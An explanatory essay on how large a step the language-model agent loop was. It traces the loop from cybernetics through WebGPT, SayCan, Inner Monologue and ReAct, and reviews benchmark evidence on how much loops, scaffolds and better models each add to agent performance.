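# Conceptual and incremental progress in AI: how large a step the agent loop was, and how breakthroughs are recognised

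## Three ways in which a step in AI can be large

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes partly from new ideas and partly from many small improvements to existing methods. It is often hard to tell which is driving an advance while it is under way. The AI agent is a recent example. An agent consists of a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a program that calls the model, carries out the action specified in the model's output, feeds back the result and repeats until the task is done. This program, the agent loop, can be very short. The programmer Simon Willison says a simple one takes a few dozen lines of code, and Mihail Eric (2026), in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, wrote the core of a working coding assistant in about 200 lines.

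Inside such loops, the best models can now finish jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached about a full working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

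Most of METR's tasks, though, are self-contained, and a program can check the answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that for their latest update they also gave models work that calls for judgment, such as designing a new test of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that agents succeeded 35% of the time in October on real research tasks of four to eight hours at the company, up from 13% in March.

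People who know these systems well disagree about whether the loop was a breakthrough, and even about whether it deserves the credit. Huntley, in *how to build a coding agent*, insists that "the model does all the heavy lifting". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks that much of the recent advance probably came from the tools and software around the model. To judge between them, we need some idea of what a language model does on its own.

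### Language models and their training

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes a text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software running the model picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and applies the function again, until the answer is complete. The output is only text. A model can write a command to open a file or run a test, but another program has to execute the command, and the result can influence the model only if that program includes it in the model's next input.

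Training sets the function's parameters, which are the numbers inside it. During pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous amount of text and gradually adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Post-training then turns this text predictor into a system that follows instructions, reasons at length or uses tools. The model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations the two stages take together, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

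Models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and the relationship is regular enough for researchers to use training compute as a rough proxy for capability. Training compute is also expensive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute used to train GPT-4. The fine-tuning methods it surveys typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, though these figures predate reasoning models, which developers train at length to work through a problem before answering. An agent loop need not involve any training, because a programmer can write one around a finished model without changing its parameters.

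The word "breakthrough" is awkward partly because it doesn't distinguish between how new an idea was, how large its effect was, and when people saw that it mattered. The transistor radio, an example from outside AI, was a modest idea with a large commercial effect, and the company that understood its parts best was slow to see its importance. In the mid-1950s, engineers at RCA, an American electronics company, built a prototype of a portable transistor radio. RCA was accomplished in every technology it needed, from the circuits to the speakers, but saw little reason to pursue a product that looked inferior. Sony, then small and fairly new, used such a radio to enter the American market. Henderson and Clark (1990) add in *Architectural Innovation* that RCA had great difficulty matching Sony's radios, even though Sony made them for many years with technology licensed from RCA.

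### How new was the idea?

Henderson and Clark studied such cases because the usual division of innovations into incremental and radical could not explain them. They distinguish a product's components from its architecture, the way the components work together. Each component embodies a core design concept. In a room fan, for instance, an electric motor is one way to turn the blade. They identify four kinds of innovation, because an innovation may replace the core concepts, rearrange the links between components, do both, or do neither.

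| | Core concepts stay the same | Core concepts change |
|---|---|---|
| **Links stay the same** | Incremental: a better blade or a stronger motor for a ceiling fan | Modular: a digital dialling device in place of an analog one in a telephone |
| **Links change** | Architectural: a portable fan | Radical: central air conditioning |

The fan examples concern a company that makes large ceiling fans with hidden motors. To make air conditioners, it would need to work with compressors and refrigerants, which require whole technical disciplines that it lacks. A portable fan has much the same blade, motor and controls as a ceiling fan. But the motor is now in the room beside the blade, inside a small housing, so the designers have to work out again how motor size, blade dimensions, weight and airflow affect one another. The company can still use what it knows about the parts, but some of what it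 knows about how they fit together becomes a handicap.

Henderson and Clark describe the distinctions as matters of degree and do not expect every innovation to fit neatly into one category. They also observe that an architectural innovation often begins with a change in a component, perhaps in its size, that makes new links possible without changing the concept behind the component.

On this scheme, the agent loop looks like an architectural innovation, because it connected language models, command lines and program loops that already existed. An improvement in one component, the models, may have made connecting them worthwhile. The fit is imperfect because developers now also post-train models to work inside loops, so the component has been changing along with the architecture. The scheme also doesn't show how large a step is, since incremental innovation can have very significant economic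 consequences over time, as Henderson and Clark point out.

### How large was the effect?

One way a step can be large is by coming earlier than the past trend would predict. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a survey of abrupt progress in older technologies, calls a jump far above the past trend of some measure a discontinuity, and gives its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose the record on a test has been rising by 2 points a year, and a new system beats it by 20 points one year after it was set. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken ten years. It took one, so the discontinuity is nine years.

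The method of AI Impacts (2019) subtracts the elapsed time, so if a century's worth of progress comes at once after a century of none, it doesn't count as a discontinuity, because progress has only returned to the trend. The group calls a jump substantial if it represents at least ten years of progress and large if it represents at least a hundred, so the nine years in the example would just miss the lower threshold. It calls a jump "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point is a real departure.

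AI measures often grow by doubling, in which case the same calculation works with doublings in place of points. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubled every four months, so four months of progress took two months, a discontinuity of two months. Even this is doubtful, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes GPT-5.2's horizon of about six hours.

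A change of slope is a lasting change in the pace of progress, whereas after a single jump progress may return to its old pace. The slope of land speed records changed soon after the first jet-propelled car, when the rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet when AI Impacts measured the records against a straight line through all of them, it found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress.

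Something similar, if much milder, has happened in AI. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The choice of measure affects the answer here too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures, and one of them showed no acceleration, since a single straight line fit it best. That measure was based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

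In practice, a jump and a change of slope can be hard to tell apart. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR investigated progress inside Anthropic in 2026 and found that the scores of the company's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing one step, at Anthropic's Claude Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks only a faster slope fits once Anthropic's internal models are included.

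Neither measure isolates the contribution of one idea, because developers also add compute and data and change their methods between one record and the next. Davidson and colleagues use the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a given improvement. The calculation has four steps.

1. Take a model trained with compute C, without the improvement, and measure its performance.
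2. Measure the performance of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach the second result.
4. Divide: the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

If the improved model does as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, the gain is 5. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. A gain of 5, if it held generally, would be worth about eleven months of ordinary progress in software.

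The gain seldom applies to every task. Toolformer, a small language model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20 on those tests. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained partly on people's ratings, had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions but none on many other language benchmarks. Extra training compute tends to help with nearly everything, while an added technique may help with only one kind of task. The gain can also vary with the size of the model. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, typically helps larger models more. The figure excludes the compute needed to run the model, which some techniques in the survey multiply by a hundred.

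### When did people see it?

Recognition covers at least three events, and they can be decades apart. People notice an idea, they notice its effect, and later they call it a breakthrough or give it some other place in the history of the field. RCA's engineers had the idea of the portable transistor radio by the mid-1950s, its effect became apparent with Sony's success, and Henderson and Clark named that kind of innovation in 1990. A paper or a prototype is good evidence for the date of the idea, and sales or test scores are good evidence for the date of the effect. Later histories are weaker evidence for either date, because a writer who knows what an idea led to can easily assume that its importance was clear from the start.

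How soon people can notice an effect depends partly on its form. A large jump is visible in the next data point, but a change of slope takes longer to establish because it requires enough later points to draw the new line. Epoch AI, for example, dated the acceleration it found to April 2024 by comparing about two years of scores on either side. Noticing an effect early also depends on access to results. METR's investigators saw results from Anthropic's unreleased models that outsiders did not have, and by Mowshowitz's account the investigators had not expected a substantial acceleration before they looked.

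Expertise can also slow recognition. Henderson and Clark attribute this to how companies work once their industry has settled on a standard design. Car engineers stopped reconsidering the gasoline engine with each new model and refined its parts instead. Knowledge of how the parts fit together became embedded in company routines, and people had little reason to question it. Xerox had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, but when competitors introduced smaller and more reliable machines in the mid-1970s, it took almost eight years to produce a competitive one and lost half its market share during that time.

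## The agent loop: how it works and where the idea came from

### One turn at a time

A language model keeps no record of earlier calls. Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* shows this with a simple chatbot that sends the model only the user's latest message. The user types that their shirt is blue and then asks what colour it is, and the model replies that it can't see the shirt. To hold a conversation, the program around the model has to store the conversation so far and resend it with each call.

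An agent loop works the same way. The program keeps a history, which begins with the user's goal, some instructions and a description of each tool. A tool is an ordinary function, such as one that reads a file or runs a command. Its description gives its name, purpose and the inputs it needs. Each turn has four steps.

1. The program sends the whole history to the model.
2. The model produces text. This often contains a thought, meaning a short piece of reasoning about what to do next, and a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format.
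3. The program detects the tool call and runs the tool.
4. The program adds the model's text and the tool's result to the history, and the next turn begins.

If the model's output contains no tool call, the program treats it as the final answer and stops. Programmers usually set a maximum number of turns as well. In pseudocode:

```
history = [instructions, tool descriptions, goal]

repeat at most MAX_TURNS times:
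    output = model(history)
    add output to history
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                 # final answer
    result = run(tool call in output)
    add result to history

return "stopped at the turn limit"
```

ByteByteGo's *The Agent Loop* contrasts agents with workflows, in which the developer fixes the sequence of model calls in advance. In an agent, the number and order of steps depend on the model's outputs, which depend in turn on what the tools return.

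Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a small program that reads prices. The program fails one of its tests, which checks that it turns various pieces of text into the right numbers.

| Turn | Thought | Tool call | Result added to the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what fails | Run the tests | The price test fails: cannot convert "1,200" to a number |
| 2 | Look at the code that converts prices | Open the file | The function passes the text straight to a number converter |
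| 3 | The comma is the problem, so remove commas first | Edit the function and rerun the tests | The price test fails: cannot convert "€15" to a number |
| 4 | The comma now works, but currency signs need removing too | Edit the function and rerun the tests | All tests pass |
| 5 | The repair is complete | None | The loop ends and the user sees a summary of the changes |

The test stops at its first error, so the problem with the euro sign appeared only after the agent had dealt with the comma. An agent that settled on a plan after turn 2 and never revised it would probably have fixed only the comma.

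The model works only from the history, so the wording of a tool's result can matter a good deal. Educated Guesswork also built a toy thermostat from a small model and two tools, one to read the temperature and one to turn on the heat. When the heating tool returned an empty result, the model wrote that it couldn't control any devices, although the program had just run the tool. Changing the result to "The heat is now on" mostly fixed the problem.

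Long tasks are hard for a loop because errors accumulate. ByteByteGo calculates that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, all ten steps of a task succeed about 60% of the time, and all twenty steps of a longer one about 36%. This assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. In programming, the agent can often recover, because a failed test shows that something went wrong and usually where.

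### Feedback before language models

The idea of correcting an action by its results is much older than AI agents. During the Second World War, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, in which a system acts to reduce the gap between the current state and its goal. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed that all purposeful behaviour requires such feedback, because signals from the goal have to direct the behaviour at some point.

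A household thermostat is the familiar example. It compares two numbers, the temperature and a setting, and switches the heating on or off by a rule that an engineer wrote. The failed test in turn 3 has the same function as the thermostat's temperature reading, but the agent has to get from an error message to a suitable change in the code, and nobody has written a rule for that.

AI researchers had long made the same cycle part of their definition of an agent. In *Agentic Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025) trace language-model agents back to several traditions, including Michael Wooldridge's 1999 account of agents that sense changes in their environment and act on them. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, gives the cycle a mathematical form. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ.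 Its context cₜ is the sequence of observations and actions so far, o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ. A policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), gives the probability of each possible next action in that context. The environment responds to the action with a new observation, and the cycle repeats.

The agent loop has this structure, with the language model as the policy. In reinforcement learning, though, the environment also returns a reward, a number that the training procedure uses to improve the policy. A loop around a finished model needs no reward because it doesn't train the model.

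The thoughts also had a precedent in cognitive architectures, which are programs that imitate human problem-solving, many of them with large sets of if–then rules. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) catalogues their control mechanisms. In Soar, for instance, if the rules don't settle what to do next, the program sets up a smaller problem, solves it and uses the result in the original one. It also stores the solution as a new rule, so it need not get stuck in the same way again. A model's thoughts can break a task into parts in much the same way, but they don't create a rule that lasts beyond the task.

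*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) takes the comparison further by likening language models to the rules in such programs, which descend from systems for rewriting one string of symbols as another. A language model also rewrites a string, by extending it, but it uses probabilities instead of fixed rules. On this view, many ways of prompting a model repeat methods that researchers had developed for rule-based agents. Pretraining gives the model an enormous stock of behaviour without anyone having to write the rules, but nobody can read the resulting rules.

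### From WebGPT to Inner Monologue

The agent loop was already an old idea by 2021. Several groups connected large language models to such a loop over about ten months, and most of their systems lacked some part of the modern version.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues came close to the agent loop in *WebGPT* (December 2021). They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and some other information, and produced one command, such as a search, a click or a quotation to save. A program carried out the command and repeated the process until the model issued a command to stop or reached a limit. Each step started with a fresh input, so the model had no memory of earlier steps beyond what the summary recorded.

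The method needed a lot of human work. Nakano and colleagues collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the browser and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, which they used to train the model and select its best answers. Raters preferred the resulting system's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, but the system had learned to use only one tool for one kind of task.

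In April 2022 Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, connected a language model to a kitchen robot. Their system, SayCan, chose among skills that the robot already had, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. It gave each skill a score:

score = P(the skill is a useful next step, given the instruction) × P(the skill will succeed, given the robot's situation)

The language model supplied the first probability, and a separately trained function supplied the second. The robot carried out the skill with the highest score, the program added that skill to the model's input, and the process repeated until the highest-scoring choice was "done". On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and carried it out 74% of the time. Without the second probability, it chose correctly only 67% of the time. The language model's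 input listed the skills chosen so far but not whether they had worked, so if the robot dropped a can, the model had no direct way to take that into account.

The company AI21 Labs concentrated on tools. Its May 2022 paper *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022) described a router that passes each request to a suitable module, such as a calculator, a database or a general language model. This helps with arithmetic. Without a calculator, GPT-3 added three-digit numbers correctly 80% of the time, but five-digit numbers only 9% of the time. Karpas and colleagues trained a model on one-digit problems to pass the right numbers to a calculator. In their tests of addition and multiplication, it then answered at least 98% of problems correctly at every length up to nine digits. One module's output could go to another, but the design did not centre on repeated action and correction, and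 developers had to train the router for each new tool.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added the feedback that SayCan lacked. After each action, the program added a sentence to the language model's input saying whether the action had succeeded or which objects were in view. The researchers did not train the model further and only put a few worked examples in its input. Across 120 trials in a kitchen, SayCan completed 31% of tasks. Reports of success and failure raised this to 49%, and adding descriptions of the objects raised it to 60%. The difference was greatest when people deliberately interfered with the robot. Inner Monologue then completed 44% of the tasks with drawers, while SayCan completed none. However, people supplied the object descriptions in these trials, so part of the gain depended on more accurate perception than the robot had.

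### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, October 2022) combined two lines of work. In chain-of-thought prompting, models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, which improved their answers to some questions, but a model that only reasons can't check its facts. Systems such as WebGPT could look things up, but they had no explicit step for reasoning about the task as a whole.

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", combines the two with a small change to the mathematical description above. The agent may choose from either A, the set of actions available in an environment, or L, the set of all possible pieces of text (together written A ∪ L). An item from L is a thought, which changes nothing in the environment and brings no new observation. The program adds the thought to the context, where it can influence every later action. A thought might divide the goal into parts, record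 which parts are complete, or propose another search after one fails.

Yao and colleagues used Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, and did not train it further for their main experiments. They wrote out a few solved examples by hand, with thoughts, actions and observations in sequence, and placed them in the model's input. There were four tests:

- HotpotQA, questions whose answers require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage.
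- FEVER, claims to classify as supported, refuted or impossible to judge from Wikipedia.
- ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, with goals such as examining a sheet of paper under a lamp.
- WebShop, a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products, in which the agent has to buy one that meets a written request.

They removed thoughts, actions, or both from the same examples to isolate the effect of each. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method got right.

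| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| ReAct combined with repeated reasoning (best version) | 35.1 | 64.6 | – | – |
| Best system trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

On the two question-answering tests, the gains from ReAct by itself were small, and on HotpotQA reasoning alone did slightly better. One reason may be the search tool, which Yao and colleagues deliberately made weak. It returned only the first five sentences of an article or the next sentence containing a given phrase. The best results came from switching between methods. In one version, if ReAct failed to finish within a few steps, the program generated 21 chains of reasoning and took the most common answer. Systems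 trained specifically for these tests still scored much higher.

ReAct did much better on the tasks that required a long series of actions. Without thoughts, the model often lost track of what it had already done in ALFWorld or failed to break the goal into parts. ReAct's 71% in ALFWorld was for the best of six sets of examples. The average was 57%, and even the worst set reached 48%, more than the best result from acting alone. When Yao and colleagues restricted the thoughts to the current goal and subgoal, in imitation of Inner Monologue, the best result fell to 53%. In WebShop, ReAct's 40% was ten percentage points above the previous best, though expert human shoppers managed about 60%.

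The ReAct researchers then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts to see how the methods fail. When reasoning alone gave a wrong answer, the cause was invented facts or reasoning in 56% of cases. None of ReAct's failures had this cause. Its most common problem was faulty reasoning, which caused 47% of its failures and included getting stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. In another 23%, the search returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

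The method also needed a capable model. With the 8-billion- and 62-billion-parameter versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting did worst of the four basic methods on HotpotQA. After fine-tuning on 3,000 successful attempts, ReAct became the best of the four, and the fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model using it beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model.

Later work has cast doubt on the explanation for ReAct's success. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, altered the examples for ALFWorld and tested four newer models. When they moved all the thoughts to the beginning of each example, so that thoughts and actions no longer alternated, three of the four models improved, and GPT-4's success rate rose from 23% to 43%. When they replaced the thoughts with a stock phrase that contained no information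 about the task, GPT-4 still reached 37%.

Verma and colleagues conclude that neither the alternation nor the content of the thoughts matters much, though the results for Claude Opus fit this less well, since its success rate fell from 57% to 30% with the stock phrase. They also found, more damagingly, that performance collapsed when the examples came from a different kind of household task, even though the tasks shared most of their actions. This suggests that the models were following the examples closely and had learned little about household tasks in general. These experiments count against ReAct's explanation of its results, but they did not test the value of the loop itself, because in every variant the agent still acted one step at a time and received a new observation after each action.

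### Was it a new idea?

The loop was arguably obvious. Rosenblueth and colleagues had tied purposeful behaviour to feedback almost eighty years before ReAct, textbooks had long described agents that perceive and act, and the program takes only a few lines of code. WebGPT, SayCan, MRKL, Inner Monologue and ReAct all appeared within ten months, which suggests that the idea followed readily once language models were good enough. ReAct describes its own idea as simple and credits Inner Monologue with the first closed loop of this kind. WebGPT may deserve that credit instead, because it had already fed the result of each command back to a model.

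The five systems are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because they were not independent. Google researchers worked on three of them, and SayCan and Inner Monologue share many authors. The final version also did not seem obvious to everyone beforehand. Nakano and colleagues wrote in 2021 that a model trained only on ordinary text could not use their browser, since it would not know the format of the commands. Ten months later, ReAct showed the model its command format with a few examples in the input. The pattern was still news to many programmers in March 2023, when Willison (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, passed on Matt Webb's description of it and Webb's point that a recent price cut had made it ten times cheaper to use.

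The better argument for a conceptual step is that the model inside the loop could work in different environments without retraining. Earlier agents generally needed a policy designed or trained for their particular environment. The system that ReAct beat on ALFWorld, for example, had learned from 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task. ReAct used one unchanged model to search an encyclopedia, move around a simulated house and shop online. Verma and colleagues' results qualify this, because the model still needed examples of the right type of task, but writing two or three examples takes far less work than collecting 100,000. Current models often need only a description of a new tool, because developers train them to use tools in general.

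The agent loop also combines functions that older agents usually kept separate. A single text history holds the plan, serves as the memory and determines the next action. A person can therefore change the agent's behaviour by editing the text, whereas changing the behaviour of an agent with a trained policy would normally mean changing its parameters. Yao and colleagues showed this with one failed ALFWorld attempt. After a person deleted a false sentence from one of the model's thoughts and added some hints to another, the agent completed the task.

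The agent loop's place among Henderson and Clark's four kinds of innovation depends on the product one starts from. For people who built language models, the loop was an architectural innovation, because it put a familiar component into a new arrangement. People who built agents already knew the cycle of observing and acting, and for them the new part was the component that chose the actions. That makes the loop closer to a modular innovation, or even a radical one if merging plan, memory and control into a single text also counts as changing the links between components. ReAct alone was a smaller step. It kept Inner Monologue's loop and prompted model but allowed a wider range of thoughts, which is nearly incremental, although the change added 18 percentage points on ALFWorld.

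The loop itself therefore existed before 2022. The new part was using a general language model as its controller, with a few examples instead of training for each task, and this emerged over several papers. The change began to make skill at training a separate policy for every environment somewhat less valuable, while knowing how to build a loop remained as useful as before.

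## How much the loop added and how much the model

Researchers can measure how much the loop and the model each contribute to an agent's performance by changing either the model or the program around it while keeping the other fixed. Changing the program allows two comparisons that are easy to confuse. Some researchers compare an agent with a model answering in a single call, which measures the effect of the loop itself. Others compare a simple loop with a more elaborate scaffold, meaning all the software that turns a model into an agent, including its tools, memory and instructions. On tasks that require action, adding a loop has usually made a large difference, while making the scaffold more elaborate has helped much less consistently.

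### The same model with and without a loop

SWE-bench contains 2,294 real programming problems from 12 popular Python packages. A system solves a problem by changing the package's code so that all the tests for that problem pass. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) compared three ways of using GPT-4 Turbo on 300 of these problems. In the simplest, a search program picked out files that looked relevant, and the model wrote its fix in a single call. In the second, the model worked in a loop with an ordinary Linux command line. The full SWE-agent system kept the loop and the command line, and added commands designed for a language model to search a project, view part of a file and replace a range of lines.

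| Set-up, all with GPT-4 Turbo | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Loop with a command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.0% | $1.67 |

The plain loop solved about four times as many problems as the single call, at eleven times the cost per problem. Part of the gain came from a worked example in the agent's input. Without it, the plain loop solved 7.3% of the problems. In the single call, the model also couldn't look for files that the search program had missed, or run code. A loop makes both possible, so these differences help to explain the result more than they undermine it.

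SWE-agent's extra commands added another seven percentage points. When Yang and colleagues removed the editing command, the success rate fell to 10.3%, slightly below that of the plain loop. But a poor tool could be worse than none. With a search tool that showed results one at a time, the success rate was 12%, compared with 15.7% with no special search tool, because the model tended to step through every result and use up its budget.

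The benefit also depended on the model. In a single call, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.8% of the full set of problems and GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3%. Inside SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo did better, solving 12.5% to Claude 3 Opus's 10.5%. This may be because Yang and colleagues had developed the commands with GPT-4 Turbo.

Davidson and colleagues tried to express improvements like these as compute-equivalent gains. Their main example of an agent was LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), which goes well beyond a basic loop by trying several possible actions, observing the results and concentrating on the most promising branches. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS outperformed GPT-4 with a few solved examples in its input. GPT-4 had taken an estimated ten times as much training compute, so the gain was more than tenfold. However, LATS used about 80 times as much compute per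 problem as ordinary prompting. On HotpotQA, they put the gain over ReAct at about 400-fold, but they estimated the effect of training compute from only two data points, so this figure deserves little weight.

They gave no figure for many agents, because a model without a scaffold can't do the task at all. One of these, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. It writes short programs for actions, saves them in a library and combines them into more complex ones, while another part of the scaffold proposes tasks suited to its current abilities. Voyager collected more items than earlier agents did in the same number of interactions, and it did worse when its designers removed parts of the scaffold. A language model with no connection to the game collects nothing, however much compute its developers use to train it, so there is no C′ to divide by C and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

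### Simple loops and elaborate scaffolds

Once an agent has a working loop, further engineering sometimes adds little. METR (2024) started with GPT-4 in a basic loop that could run commands and Python code, then improved the scaffold in stages, adding tools for editing files, browsing and structured reasoning. In the last stage, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second copy, trained on about 9,000 human ratings, chose among them. The success rate on 195 tasks rose from 30% to 38%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two publicly available agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, used the same model and did noticeably worse than the basic loop.

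Two years later, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two commercial coding agents whose scaffolds the companies had optimised for their own models. METR had already measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in a simple ReAct loop and of GPT-5 in Triframe, a scaffold in which several copies of the model propose and rate each action. It then measured Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and resampled the results many times to see whether any difference could be due to chance. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

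People normally use these products interactively, but the test had no user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help. METR's time-horizon estimates are also imprecise, so the test could have missed a moderate difference. Still, neither model did clearly better on long software tasks with its own company's scaffold.

Other researchers have found larger effects, mostly on other kinds of task. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs. A specialised scaffold was more accurate than a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

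Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard's data and found that a specialised scaffold sometimes reached the same accuracy as the general one at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance falls about tenfold each year, so a good choice of scaffold could reduce costs as much as two years of progress. When they predicted scores from the benchmark and the price of a run, adding the scaffold improved the predictions more than adding the model did.

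That last result is less striking than it sounds, because allowing for price removes some of the models' contribution if better models cost more to run. All the measured gains also depend on the one general scaffold used as the baseline, as Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a larger set of the leaderboard's results without adjusting for price. They found that models and scaffolds accounted for similar amounts of variation, and could not tell which accounted for more. Six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds, so any estimate from these data is rough.

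Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely the rankings of models under two scaffolds agree, on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.15 on Online Mind2Web and 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found some of the hundredfold differences in cost on CORE-Bench Hard, so the scaffold can evidently change the cost a great deal while leaving the ranking mostly intact.

These results come largely from older models, and one might expect better models to depend less on their scaffolds. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, preregistered that prediction and tested it on five recent models. GAIA's questions require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted them in a ReAct loop, in a scaffold that writes a complete plan before acting, and in one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater.

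| Model | Gap between best and worst scaffold on the harder questions |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 points |

The prediction failed, because Opus is the most capable of the three Claude models but had a larger gap than Sonnet. Opus's gap doubled to 28 points when Starace left out runs that a software fault had interrupted. Starace also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of the problems in one version of SWE-bench when testers put little effort into getting the best out of it, and 62% when they put in a lot.

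The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of scaffolds. The ReAct agent had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for some of its lower scores. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode, and a separate planning stage may help more when a model can't reason at length before it acts.

It is also easy to see small differences between scaffolds that aren't real, and few people who recommend a new scaffold have run it 50 times. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, tested "caveman mode", an add-on meant to save money by making coding agents write very tersely. After two runs of one task, the average cost was $12 with the add-on and $40 without it. After 50 runs, the averages were $18 and $24. On two other tasks, the add-on probably made the results worse.

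### The same loop with a better model

METR's 2024 experiment also held the loop fixed and changed the model. In the basic loop, the raw pretrained version of GPT-4 completed 5% of the tasks, and the post-trained version OpenAI released in June 2023 completed 30%. That gain was three times the gain from all of METR's work on the scaffold, and about the same as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold. METR spent only a day or two getting the raw model to work as an agent, so the real difference may be smaller. OpenAI's post-training also covered much more than tool use, and the experiment can't separate the effect of training on tool use from the effect of the rest.

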